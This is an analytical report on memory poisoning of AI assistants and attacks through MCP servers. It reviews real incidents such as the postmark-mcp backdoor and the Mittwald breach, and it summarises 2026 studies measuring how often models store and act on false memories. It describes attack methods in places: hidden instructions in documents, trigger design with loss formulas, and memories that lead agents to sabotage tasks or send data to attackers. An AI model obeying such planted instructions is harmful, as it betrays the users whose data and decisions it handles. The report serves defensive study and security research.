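These figures count attempts, and some of the 50 prompts may never have changed an assistant's memory. Microsoft did not report how many people received or clicked the links, or how many assistants saved a memory because of them. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot.

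The researchers thought the scale and variety of the cases suggested the technique was already widespread. That is hard to judge from 31 companies without knowing how many others they could have found. They also counted links in email, although the buttons mostly appear on websites, so they would have missed any company whose links nobody had emailed.

Every case in the study involved a real business, and none involved hackers or scammers. The study shows that companies have tried to influence assistants' memories for commercial gain, but it is not evidence of criminal memory poisoning. Microsoft warns of much worse outcomes, such as a business owner losing the company's reserves after biased advice about cryptocurrency, but these scenarios are hypothetical. However, a fraudster could use the same kind of link and would need to change little more than the name of the company to remember.

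### The fake Postmark server

The first widely reported malicious MCP server outside research was an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let an assistant send email through the email delivery service Postmark. Koi, a company that sells protection against malicious software packages, found it in September 2025. Postmark had its own server of the same name on GitHub, and according to Koi, the attacker copied that server's code and published it on npm. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm.

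Early versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied each outgoing email to the attacker's address. These emails could include password resets, invoices or confidential documents, and the intended recipients could not see that anyone else had received them.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and released the hostile version on September 17. Developers therefore had two days to begin trusting the earlier versions, which does not fit well with Koi's description of a tool they had come to rely on before it became hostile. However, a new user who saw the version number might have assumed that the package had a longer history.

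Koi published its findings on September 25, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. The deletion prevented new installations, but existing copies would keep sending emails to the attacker until users removed them.

#### A backdoor in the code

The hostile line was added to the server's code and the model never read it, so the attack was not tool poisoning. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* makes it sound like tool poisoning by saying that the line "told agents" to copy the emails.

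Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* includes the full code of version 1.0.18. The model receives only the tool's name and short descriptions of its inputs, such as "Recipient email address", none of which mention a blind copy. The model proposes an ordinary email, and the server blind-copies the attacker after receiving the call. The server then reports that it has sent the email and names only the recipient the model chose. Snyk therefore classifies this as a code backdoor rather than an attack through prompts or context.

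The code also shows that the theft was slightly narrower than Koi's "every email". The server's second tool, which sent emails from templates, did not contain the hostile line.

Because the attack was in the tool's code rather than its description, a model that refused every poisoned description would still have used the tool. An approval window that displayed every input in full would have looked normal. For anyone who updated from an earlier version, this was a rug pull, but a client that compared the old and new tool descriptions would have found nothing suspicious. To find the attack, someone had to compare the code or notice the extra recipient in the mail logs.

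#### How many people it affected

Koi called its estimate of the damage a guess. It started with 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% of them were in active use:

*1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations*

It then assumed that each organisation sent between 10 and 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day.

The estimate is probably too high. The Hacker News reported 1,643 total downloads, only slightly more than Koi's weekly figure. Some users may have downloaded a version without the hostile line and never updated. One organisation can also download a package several times, and automated systems download packages that nobody uses. Koi gave no evidence for the 20% and did not name any affected organisation. The package did contain hostile code, but the number of emails it copied is unknown.

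### Malware disguised as MCP servers

In 2026, criminals used fake MCP servers to spread malware on a larger scale. Straiker, another security company, found a copy of a server for health data from the Oura Ring, a wearable device. The copy installed software that steals passwords and other credentials. The group behind it created a network of fake GitHub accounts to make the project look legitimate and got the server listed in genuine MCP registries.

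Island later found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as MCP servers or skills (add-ons for AI agents). This wave peaked in April 2026, and the fake AI tools appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues. The wider operation had over 14 million downloads, including downloads from repositories unrelated to AI.

The most recent case, reported in December 2026, involved fake MCP servers for traders on two cryptocurrency exchanges. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), the security company Apiiro found that the attackers had manipulated GitHub's search results, and one of their repositories came first in 18 of the 54 searches Apiiro tried. A user had to download the server and connect it to an agent such as Claude or Cursor. The server installed malware on Windows as soon as the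 agent started it, before the agent had called any tool, so an approval window for a tool call would have appeared too late.

Part of the malware watched the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaced them with the attackers' own. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900 at November 16 prices, according to Apiiro, which did not publish the number of victims. The attackers had also spread malware by other means, so the fake MCP servers may account for only some of the money.

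An attacker can also reach users through software that a legitimate server depends on. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that a worm hit MCP-themed Python packages in June 2026 and searched for the keys of AI coding assistants. It also describes a test by the security company Corelight in which one server, set to run a fixed version, ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed. The test involved no attack, but it shows how hostile code could enter a server whose own version number had not changed.

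None of the fake servers depended on deceiving the model. Invariant Labs' calculator attack worked only if the model followed an instruction in the tool description to read a private key, but a program running on the user's computer can often read the key file directly. Criminals who can get someone to run their program therefore have little reason to write a poisoned description, which might fail.

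When a chat assistant connects to a server on someone else's computer, however, the server's code cannot open the user's files, so the tool description is one of the few ways the server's operator can reach the user's other data. These malware campaigns provide little evidence about how often attackers try to use tool descriptions this way.

### The Mittwald break-in

Attackers can also break into a legitimate MCP server. Mittwald, a German web hosting company, ran one that let customers manage their websites through an AI assistant. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reported that an attacker used a flaw in the server to compromise 56 customer projects.

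According to the company's timeline (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Mittwald*), the attacker first tested the flaw on October 21, 2026, and then behaved like an ordinary customer while setting up test accounts. On October 27 the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes, which let them read session tokens, the temporary credentials that keep people logged in. Mittwald noticed on November 4 and shut down the MCP server. A second attack came the night before November 12, and Mittwald again closed its customer portal and other access.

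Mittwald's managing director thought the attacker had used AI because only seconds passed between some steps. As Martin notes, the company offered no other evidence, and ordinary scripts can also work faster than a person. The attacker attacked the server directly through their own account, so no customer's assistant had to follow a hostile instruction. MCP mattered because it added a service that Mittwald had to secure.

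The figure of 56 projects counts what an attacker compromised, unlike the figures for downloads, repositories and prompts in the other cases. Surveys of insecure servers are even less useful for counting victims. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX examined 15,465 publicly listed servers and found that the marketplaces did not vet them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes assistants, including Claude's chat version, that installed or suggested abandoned servers. Some of these servers had serious flaws, but the researchers had not seen anyone exploit them.

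### Rare or hard to detect?

Attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly, according to David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia. He says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) that most demonstrations come from researchers, which gives organisations time to prepare. The known cases support him. Microsoft found marketers using memory poisoning, and the criminals behind the fake MCP servers used ordinary malware instead. High success rates in laboratory tests do not contradict him, because they do not measure how often anyone attempts an attack.

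Kasabji also says this conclusion needs caution, mainly because a poisoned memory may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account, so ordinary security tools may not detect it. Any delay before the memory takes effect makes detection harder. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks in which some types passed checks on individual steps and became apparent only in later interactions.

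This explains how attacks could go unreported, but it is not evidence that they are happening. Some attacks would probably be discovered anyway. If a false memory led someone to pay a fraudster instead of a supplier, the supplier would eventually ask for the money, and an investigator could look for the entry in the assistant's memory. A memory that made an assistant recommend one company slightly more often might never cause a complaint. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence that payment fraud through memory is rare than it is that biased recommendations are rare.

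Even when someone finds a suspicious memory, its origin may be unclear. Chris Latimer is chief executive of Vectorize, which works on memory for AI agents. He said in Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026) that investigators mostly need to know where a memory came from, such as an MCP server, a tool's response or someone inside the organisation. Without a record of the source, they may be unable to tell an attack from a mistake by the assistant.

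The companies that run the assistants can best measure the problem, because they store the memories and could search for the same suspicious entry across many accounts. They could start with the prompts Microsoft published, since an assistant that followed one would probably have saved the name of the company in the prompt along with a phrase such as "trusted source".

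## 2026: how often memory poisoning succeeds in tests

Outside the companies that run the assistants, the best evidence on how well memory poisoning works comes from laboratory tests, which can show how often attacks succeed and where they fail. The AgentPoison and MINJA tests gave the attacker more access than a stranger has to someone's personal assistant. In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues published tests in which a more realistic attacker controls only a document.

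They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning, because the false memory has no effect until a later conversation brings it up.

### Writing, retrieving and using a false memory

Let *m* be the false memory, *M* the existing store, *U* the user's question together with the hostile document, and *U′* the input to a later conversation. The attack succeeds only if it gets through three stages:

1. Writing: the assistant's writing mechanism selects the false memory, so *m ∈ W(U, M)*, and the store becomes *M′*.
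2. Retrieval: the later conversation brings the memory back, so *m ∈ R(U′, M′)*.
3. Use: the answer reflects the false memory in the way the attacker wanted.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured a rate for each stage. The injection rate is the share of hostile documents that caused the assistant to store a memory with the intended meaning. The retrieval rate is the share of stored false memories that came back later. The use rate is the share of retrieved false memories that changed what the assistant said or did. Since retrieval and use count only the cases that survived the stage before,

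*overall success rate = injection rate × retrieval rate × use rate*

According to the paper's abstract, poisoned memories caused the attacker's intended actions in 60–89% of evaluations. This figure measures how often a model acts on a false memory that is already stored, and it applies only when the user's later question is related to that memory. The overall success rate can be far lower because the model may never store the false memory.

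### One template for every document

Rehberger wrote his attacks by hand and had to reword them when they stopped working. Pulipaka and colleagues automated the search for wording, aiming for a single template that would work in any document and with any false memory.

Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 wrote each version of the template. The researchers placed it in three documents and gave them to a practice target, GLM-4.7-Flash. Kimi then reviewed the target's responses, explained why the attack had failed, and wrote the next version accordingly. About 200 rounds produced 30 promising templates. The researchers kept the ten that worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5 and chose the final one by testing those ten on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

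A second program reworded the false memories to make them easier to retrieve. It started with a set of questions *q₁, …, qₙ* that a user might plausibly ask and searched for the rewording *r* that came closest to them on average:

*maximise (1/n) Σ sim(e(r), e(qᵢ))*

Here *e* converts a text into its embedding and *sim* is cosine similarity. One model generated up to 100 rewordings of each memory, and another filtered out any that changed its meaning. The best versions often used many synonyms or sounded like a request the user had typed. The attacker needs only a reasonable guess about what the user will ask.

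The main test used 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including court cases, emails, patents, computer code and company earnings calls. In 500 pairs, the memory was a "behaviour" memory, meant to influence what the assistant said. These memories recorded a fondness for a brand, a political belief, or an invented personal detail such as a large debt. The other 200 pairs used "action" memories, meant to make an agent do something harmful, such as sabotage a task or send data to the attacker.

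### How often the models stored the memory

The researchers tested six models, with memories written either by the model itself through a tool or by a separate memory manager.

| Model | Behaviour, written by tool | Behaviour, written by manager | Action, written by tool | Action, written by manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
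| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

(An appendix gives 82.2% for DeepSeek's tool-written behaviour memories, instead of 96.2%.)

A separate manager lowered the injection rate for every model in the table, sometimes by a lot. GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the action memories when it wrote them itself, compared with 46.5% when a manager wrote them. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that, with a manager, the assistant first had to include the false claim in its reply, and the manager then had to select it for storage. The manager's model also mattered, with a 2.6-fold difference between the most and least vulnerable. A manager therefore provides some protection, but it still stored more than half of the behaviour memories for four of the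 six models, and three-quarters for a fifth, GPT-5.5.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better than the other models on action memories. When an attack on its tool-written memory produced no entry, Claude had explicitly refused in 41.9% of the behaviour cases and 61.2% of the action cases, often telling the user that the document contained an injection. When attacks on them failed, the other models had usually answered the question and ignored the hidden text, which kept the injected text out of memory but gave the user no reason to distrust the document. When an attack on Claude succeeded, it saved the memory without any sign of hesitation.

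Each result depends partly on the application around the model. The researchers imitated how each company presents documents and memory tools to its model, partly from leaked system prompts. When they moved GPT-5.5 from its own setup to ones modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, its injection rate fell. Claude stayed comparatively resistant to action memories even in more permissive setups, so the researchers suggest its safety training may be responsible.

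The attack's wording also affected how often it succeeded. An older attack, which hid the false memory in a made-up user review, succeeded in less than 5% of behaviour cases on the two GPT models with tool-written memory, while the new template succeeded in over 99%. An assistant that resists one attack may therefore be open to a slightly different one, and another template could succeed against Claude more often than the 6.5% measured here.

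The researchers also measured attention in six smaller open models to see what distinguished successful attacks. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its context while producing a word. Each model that stored any false memories gave more attention to the hidden text, on average, when the attack worked. But GPT-OSS-20B gave the hidden text a noticeable share of its attention and stored none of 125 false memories. Apparently, a model has to give the text attention and also treat it as a request from the user.

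### Related and unrelated questions

For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues put 400 of the false memories in a store alongside ordinary ones. They then started a new conversation without the hostile document. Half of the new questions were related to the false memory. They tested behaviour memories in short conversations, and action memories in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act as an agent with files and tools.

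When the question was related to the false memory, a small model that selected relevant memories retrieved 90–95% of the false behaviour memories and 94–98% of the false action memories. When the question was unrelated, the rates were 3–8% and 13–18%, respectively.

Searching by embeddings was less selective because it returns a fixed number of entries, however poor the match. With 15 entries returned from a store of 40 to 60, unrelated questions brought back 34–44% of the false behaviour memories. Returning only five reduced this to 3–6%. The same cut had almost no effect on action memories, which came back in 98–99% of cases even when the question was unrelated, apparently because instructions about handling files or reports are so similar.

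The models also used false memories much less often when the question was unrelated to them. They used 42–85% of behaviour memories when the question was related and at most 6% when it was not. For action memories, the figures were 60–89% and 6–17%. Loading a false memory into every conversation therefore does not necessarily compromise every conversation. However, the false memories in this test mostly concerned a particular subject or task. Rehberger's SpAIware planted an instruction that applied to every reply, and these figures provide little evidence about that kind of memory.

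A false memory works best when it looks like something the assistant should consider. A helpful assistant will adjust its advice if the store records that the user has a certain illness, and it may recommend a brand recorded as the user's favourite. The researchers call this contextual assimilation. The model can follow the false memory while appearing to do exactly what the user asked, so a user checking the answer may see nothing wrong.

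Instructions to steal data were among the hardest memories to plant, but once stored, they had the highest use rate of any action category in all six models, from 44.4% for Claude to 66.7% for Gemini. A plausible explanation is that a request to send files to an outside address looks suspicious in a stranger's document but looks like an established habit in the user's own memory. If so, a model's caution helps most before it saves a memory.

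### Multiplying the rates

The stages can now be put together. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, with action memories it wrote itself and a related question later, the separate rates give

*0.885 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.67*

or about 67%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they give

*0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.04*

or about 4%. Claude acted on a retrieved memory in 60% of cases, which is not much better than DeepSeek. Nearly all of the difference between them comes from the first stage.

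Multiplying in this way assumes that the written memories are typical of those used in the later tests. They may not be, because Pulipaka and colleagues tested later use on a fixed set of memories, including many that a particular model would have refused to store. They did this to have enough cases to measure for Claude, which stored few. In an appendix, they also followed the same cases through all the stages for five of the models. The table compares the two approaches for action memories and related questions.

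| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used | Product of the three | Same cases followed throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 57% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67% | not reported |

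The two differ by no more than four percentage points, except on GPT-5.4. The gap there comes mainly from the writing stage, where GPT-5.4 stored 81% of these memories in the appendix analysis and 97% in the main one. DeepSeek has no combined figure, so its 67% is an estimate.

Three of 100 attacks on Claude worked (3%). Claude later retrieved all three of the poisoned memories it had stored, and each had its intended effect. An attacker who could try several templates and needed only one to work would have had an 8% success rate.

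For behaviour memories, the combined rate ranged from 41% on GPT-5.4 to 73.9% on Gemini when the question was related. Claude's rate was 52%, so its resistance to harmful actions did not extend to false preferences and beliefs. When the question was unrelated and a model selected which memories to retrieve, the combined rate was at most 1% for behaviour memories and 5% for action memories. Loading every memory into the context raised the maximum for action memories to 11%.

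These rates each cover a single later conversation, but a false memory can stay in the store for months, and it has more chances to work the more often the user asks about its subject. The risk to a real person therefore depends heavily on how well the attacker has guessed what that person talks about, which no laboratory rate includes.

### Twenty-four successes out of 25

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Kimi stored it in 22 of 25.

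The researchers chose the 25 cases from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these numbers are not base rates. This matters a great deal for Claude, because its injection rates in the main test work out at about 48% over all 700 pairs and 6.5% for action memories. Of the cases chosen from those successes, 96% worked again, which shows that the attacks are repeatable but not how often a new document would succeed.

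The live test also stopped once the assistant had stored the memory, so it did not measure whether the assistant retrieved the memory in a later conversation or whether the memory changed anything there.

It does show that the laboratory setup was realistic enough to be useful. The researchers had to reconstruct parts of each product from leaked or guessed prompts, so the real products might have had protections that the copies lacked. Any such protections seldom stopped attacks that had already worked on the copies.

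### Agents that remember eagerly

A hostile document is only one way for a false memory to form. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, set out four "write channels" through which agents add to their long-term memory:

- Explicit instruction: text in the context tells the agent to remember something, and it does.
- Standing policy: the system prompt tells the agent to save anything important, and the agent judges for itself what qualifies.
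- Compaction: when the context fills up or a session ends, the agent condenses the conversation and saves the summary.
- Experience: after completing a task, the agent turns the steps it took into a procedure, or skill, for next time.

Only attacks that use an explicit instruction need text that looks like a command. A standing policy of saving useful information can be exploited with a plain false statement. In one example from the paper, a network guide describes entering a password at a certain website as the normal way to stay connected. An agent with this policy may well save that claim, and the guide contains no suspicious instruction to detect. Compaction is more likely to keep claims that are repeated in the context, so an attacker can state the same claim several times. The attacker can also make the text long enough to fill the context and trigger the summary.

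Skills carry a further risk because some agents revise them after each use. If a skill with a hostile step runs without an error, the agent may conclude that every step belongs there and base later versions on the poisoned one.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases covering six types of attack, and ran it on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES. Both used the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "Stored" is the share of cases in which the false memory entered the store. "Influenced" is the share of stored memories that affected the answer to a related question in a new session, so it combines retrieval and use.

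| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: influenced | HERMES: stored | HERMES: influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| A command that waits for the user's next reply | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| A claim repeated so that the summary keeps it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| A false fact worded as ordinary knowledge | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
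| An invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| A task designed to become a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

The researchers attribute this difference to how readily each agent uses its memory. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also copies its saved memories into the system prompt at the start of each session, as ChatGPT did with its first saved entries, so a false memory is present before the user types anything. These features help HERMES with long tasks, but they also help attackers. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

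This explanation is convincing for retrieval, since the mechanism is clear and the difference is large. It is less certain that eagerness explains everything, because the comparison covers only two programs, which also differ in other ways.

Rehberger used the conditional command, which waits for the user to say "yes", on Gemini. Two years after he described it, the technique still got into OpenClaw's memory almost four times as often as a direct command. But most of the memories it planted there had no later effect, so the overall success rates were close, at roughly 9% and 8%. A test that measured only writing to memory would have made the conditional command look much more dangerous than the direct one.

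Dash and colleagues used only one model, which is a serious limitation because Pulipaka and colleagues found results ranging from 6.5% to 97% across six models. For emails, Slack messages and web pages, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted outside data instead of having it fetch the text. A real product may not label such text so clearly.

### Memory systems that rewrite what they store

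Two unrelated research teams released papers called *MemPoison* in 2026. The one from May describes an attack, and the one from July a benchmark.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026; not the Wang behind MCPTox) aims to fix a weakness in earlier attacks such as AgentPoison and MINJA, which work best when an agent stores text exactly as it receives it. Newer memory systems such as Mem0, LangMem and A-Mem use a model to extract the important facts and reword them. This can break an attack that depends on a trigger phrase, because the system may discard the phrase as noise, store it separately from the harmful content, or reword it so that it no longer matches.

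Their attack has a countermeasure for each. It puts the trigger and the harmful content into one sentence in which neither makes sense without the other, so the system is more likely to keep them together. It also makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because a model summarising a conversation usually leaves names unchanged. Finally, it adjusts the trigger so that texts containing it have similar embeddings that are far from those of ordinary texts.

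The program that searches for a trigger minimises a separate loss for each property it needs. The loss for looking like a name is the average of

*−log p(name | context)*

over the trigger's words, where *p* is the probability that a separate model recognises the word as part of a name. The loss for staying away from ordinary memories is the average of

*max(0, δ − distance)*

where *distance* is how far a text containing the trigger lies from the centre of a group of ordinary texts. It is zero once the distance exceeds the safety margin *δ*, so the program gains nothing by moving the trigger still further away. Another loss pulls the texts that contain the trigger towards their common centre, much as AgentPoison's compactness loss does.

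Wang and colleagues gave each agent 2,000 ordinary memories and added one poisoned memory through a single turn of conversation. They then asked 100 questions containing the trigger. The table shows how often a personal assistant's answers followed the poisoned memory.

| Attack | Text stored as received | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison (adapted) | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
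| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| *MemPoison* | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

The older attacks almost never succeeded on LangMem and Mem0, which is another reason to be cautious about the high success rates in the AgentPoison and MINJA papers. However, AgentPoison was not designed for an attacker who can only converse with the agent, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt it. Their own attack succeeded in 77–95% of tests across the three memory systems and three agents that gave personal, medical and financial advice.

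When the researchers removed the sentence that binds the trigger to the content, the success rate on Mem0 fell to zero. Removing the part that makes the trigger look like a name had a much smaller effect on the personal assistant, where the rate fell from 95% to 68%. Triggers of three tokens worked best, because a single token was too common to identify the right memory and the memory system tended to reword longer triggers.

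One of their comparisons used no trigger. The researchers simply stated the harmful content in conversation, and the three memory systems still stored it in 87–100% of attempts. Selecting and rewriting text removes clutter but evidently does not check whether a clear statement is true. These systems accepted statements that appeared to come from the user, which may be why the rates are higher than in most of the manager tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, where the statement came from a document.

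As with AgentPoison, the trigger has to appear again in a later conversation, which is hard to arrange with a consumer assistant. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a web page or email that the user will ask about, or placing it in a chat that many people share with one assistant. A shared chat suits the attack because a colleague, or anyone who has taken over a colleague's account, can both plant the memory and mention the trigger. Against a private assistant, the attacker would need the user to open two hostile texts at different times. The false memories that Pulipaka and colleagues tested need only a question on the relevant subject.

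### False memories in pieces

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) examines how the form of a false memory affects its success. The researchers wrote 12,760 test cases, reviewed 2,575 by hand and kept 1,227. The cases take three forms.

A direct case uses one plainly false entry, such as a claim that a company's software now runs at an address that belongs to the attacker. A split case spreads the same claim over several entries. One might list two places to run the software, another might describe the new one as faster, and a third might give its address. The entries look harmless until the agent reads them together. A dormant case sets a rule for a particular occasion, such as to send a hidden copy of the monthly financial report to an outside address.

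Across ten models with no defences, the agents gave the attacker's intended answer in 45.37% of direct cases, 51.73% of split cases and 76.72% of dormant cases. The overall rate ranged from 54.67% for GPT-4o to 66.87% for GPT-5. Without the false memories, the same models answered correctly in about 94% of cases.

Gao and colleagues describe the three forms as increasingly difficult to defend against. Even without a defense, dormant memories work best of the three. This is probably because the rule applies only when the test question mentions the occasion that triggers it, so the memory closely matches the question and reads as an instruction for that exact task. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that memories related to the question had an advantage. Split memories are at a disadvantage because the agent usually has to retrieve all the pieces at once.

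Vulnerability also depended on how the memory stored text. Systems that kept whole passages were the most vulnerable, followed by those that summarised them. Systems that broke text into separate facts were the most resistant, because this scattered the attacker's claim. False memories succeeded more often when they arrived through a tool's output or another agent's message than through the user's own input. This matters for assistants with connectors because they read a lot of text from tools.

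#### Checking that the memory was the cause

A wrong answer after a poisoning attempt does not prove that the false memory caused it. Gao and colleagues tested this by removing memories and asking the question again. If *d* measures how much the answer changes, the influence of a single memory *i* is

*Δᵢ = d(answer with all memories, answer without i)*

For a pair of memories, they calculate

*Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δ(i and j removed together)*

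If an attack needs two memories and removing either one completely restores the correct answer, each memory has an influence of 1. The pair also has an influence of 1, so *Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1*. If the two memories affected the answer independently, their effects would add up and *Ω* would be zero. The average for the split cases was 0.176, which suggests that the memories worked together to some extent.

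Dormant memories' influence was 0.242 higher on average for questions that mentioned the occasion that triggers them than for ordinary questions.

When a false memory had reached the model and the answer was wrong, removing the memory corrected the answer in 95.7% of direct cases, 88.9% of split cases and 92.2% of dormant cases. The false memory was therefore responsible for the large majority of these errors, whereas AgentPoison's figures left some doubt about how much the poisoned records contributed.

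Gao and colleagues selected cases whose text the memory systems could store, and in some of them the attacker speaks to the agent directly as its user. The 45–77% is therefore not the chance that a hostile document takes over an assistant. Much of the resistance that Pulipaka and colleagues measured in Claude came from refusing to store a stranger's text, a step that Gao's benchmark mostly skips.

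### Newer models

Newer models were not consistently safer in these tests. GPT-5 followed false memories more often than GPT-4o in the benchmark by Gao and colleagues. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 stored slightly fewer false action memories than GPT-5.4 but was more likely to let a false preference or belief influence its answer (a combined rate of 58% against 41%). Wang and colleagues found that poisoning succeeded less often on the newer model, at 85% on GPT-5.4 against 95% on GPT-4o-mini.

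Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the main evidence that a model can do much better, at least at refusing to store harmful instructions. But the main results included only one Claude model, so the researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's models were improving or this one happened to resist this template.

By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI had each released or announced a successor to the models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 were older still. The rates apply to assistants as they were in the first half of the year. A company can also change what its assistant stores or retrieves without changing the model. The large differences between OpenClaw and HERMES, which ran the same model, suggest that such a change could affect the rates as much as a new model would.

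## 2026: the dispute over who must secure MCP

Even an MCP server published by an honest developer can have a security flaw. Connecting an assistant to that server gives outsiders a new way to reach the flaw, because they can hide instructions in a web page that lead the model to call the server with harmful inputs. In 2026, security researchers, Anthropic and developers disagreed about who should prevent these attacks.

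### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Git is a program that records the history of a software project. Anthropic maintains an official MCP server for it, which runs on the user's own computer. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws that an indirect prompt injection could exploit:

- A user could limit the server to one repository when setting it up, but the server never compared this setting with the location in the model's call. The model could therefore work on any repository on the computer.
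- One tool turned a folder into a new repository. It accepted any folder, including one with SSH keys in it, and the model could then use the server's other tools to read the contents into its context.
- The tool for comparing versions passed the model's text straight to Git, which could interpret it as an option. One of Git's options writes the result to a file, so a call could overwrite a file of the attacker's choice, usually with nothing.

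The Git server could not send the files it read to anyone, so stealing them required another tool. Adding Anthropic's official file server created a worse problem, because an attacker who got the model to use both servers could run any command on the computer. The Git server could create a repository but not write its settings, which can name a command for Git to run whenever someone adds certain files. The file server could write those settings. Many coding applications can write files themselves, so some users were exposed without a separate file server.

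Cyata, which sells security software for AI agents, stressed that the flaws worked in the server's default configuration. This was true of reading and overwriting files, but running a command required the second tool. Cyata also gave no success rate for the injection. The full attack takes about six tool calls, and a model or an attentive user might refuse any of them.

Cyata reported the missing location checks on June 24, 2025. Anthropic classed the report as merely informative the next day, then reopened it in July after Cyata showed how to overwrite files and run commands. The last fix came on December 17. According to The Hacker News (2026), the fixes are in server versions 2025.9.25 and 2025.12.18.

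Anthropic had written this server, so nobody disputed that Anthropic had to fix it. Responsibility is less clear when the official code works as intended and other developers use it unsafely.

### A command that runs even when it fails

An MCP client starts a local server through a method called stdio, in which MCP's official software kits run a command from the client's settings.

On April 15, 2026, the security company OX objected that the MCP software development kits run whatever command they receive. Its paper *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design decision built into the kits for every supported programming language. If the command does not start an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after running the command.

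This is harmless when the computer's owner or the application's developer writes the command, but dangerous when an application lets a stranger supply it. Letta, a platform for building agents with memory, offered only internet connections on its settings page, but its servers also accepted stdio settings. OX Security altered a request on its way to Letta and ran a command on the company's production servers. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, didn't require a login, and OX found more than 915 copies reachable from the internet. In all, OX ran commands on six live platforms.

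In one attack that starts with prompt injection, the victim copies a prompt from the attacker's website into Windsurf, a coding application. When Windsurf opens the site, it receives different text, with hidden instructions that lead the model to add a new server to Windsurf's settings. Windsurf then runs that server's command without asking the user. OX describes the attack as "zero-click", although the victim has to visit the site and copy the prompt.

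OX's most quoted figure, up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, is its own estimate. It counted just over 7,000 publicly accessible servers, so by its own account most of the 200,000 are not open to the internet. Its figure of 150 million downloads includes developers who never let outsiders supply a command. The technical finding is sound, but these figures overstate its scope. Smimite makes the same criticism of the headline in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*.

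### The case for each side

Anthropic told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because changing the settings file requires the user's explicit permission. It considered the behaviour expected and left input checking to developers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that LangChain, whose software passes stdio settings to the official kits, gave the same answer. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio.

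There is a good argument for this position. Code that starts local servers has to run programs, and almost any program could be a legitimate server. The application can check whether a command came from the computer's owner or a stranger, but the kit cannot.

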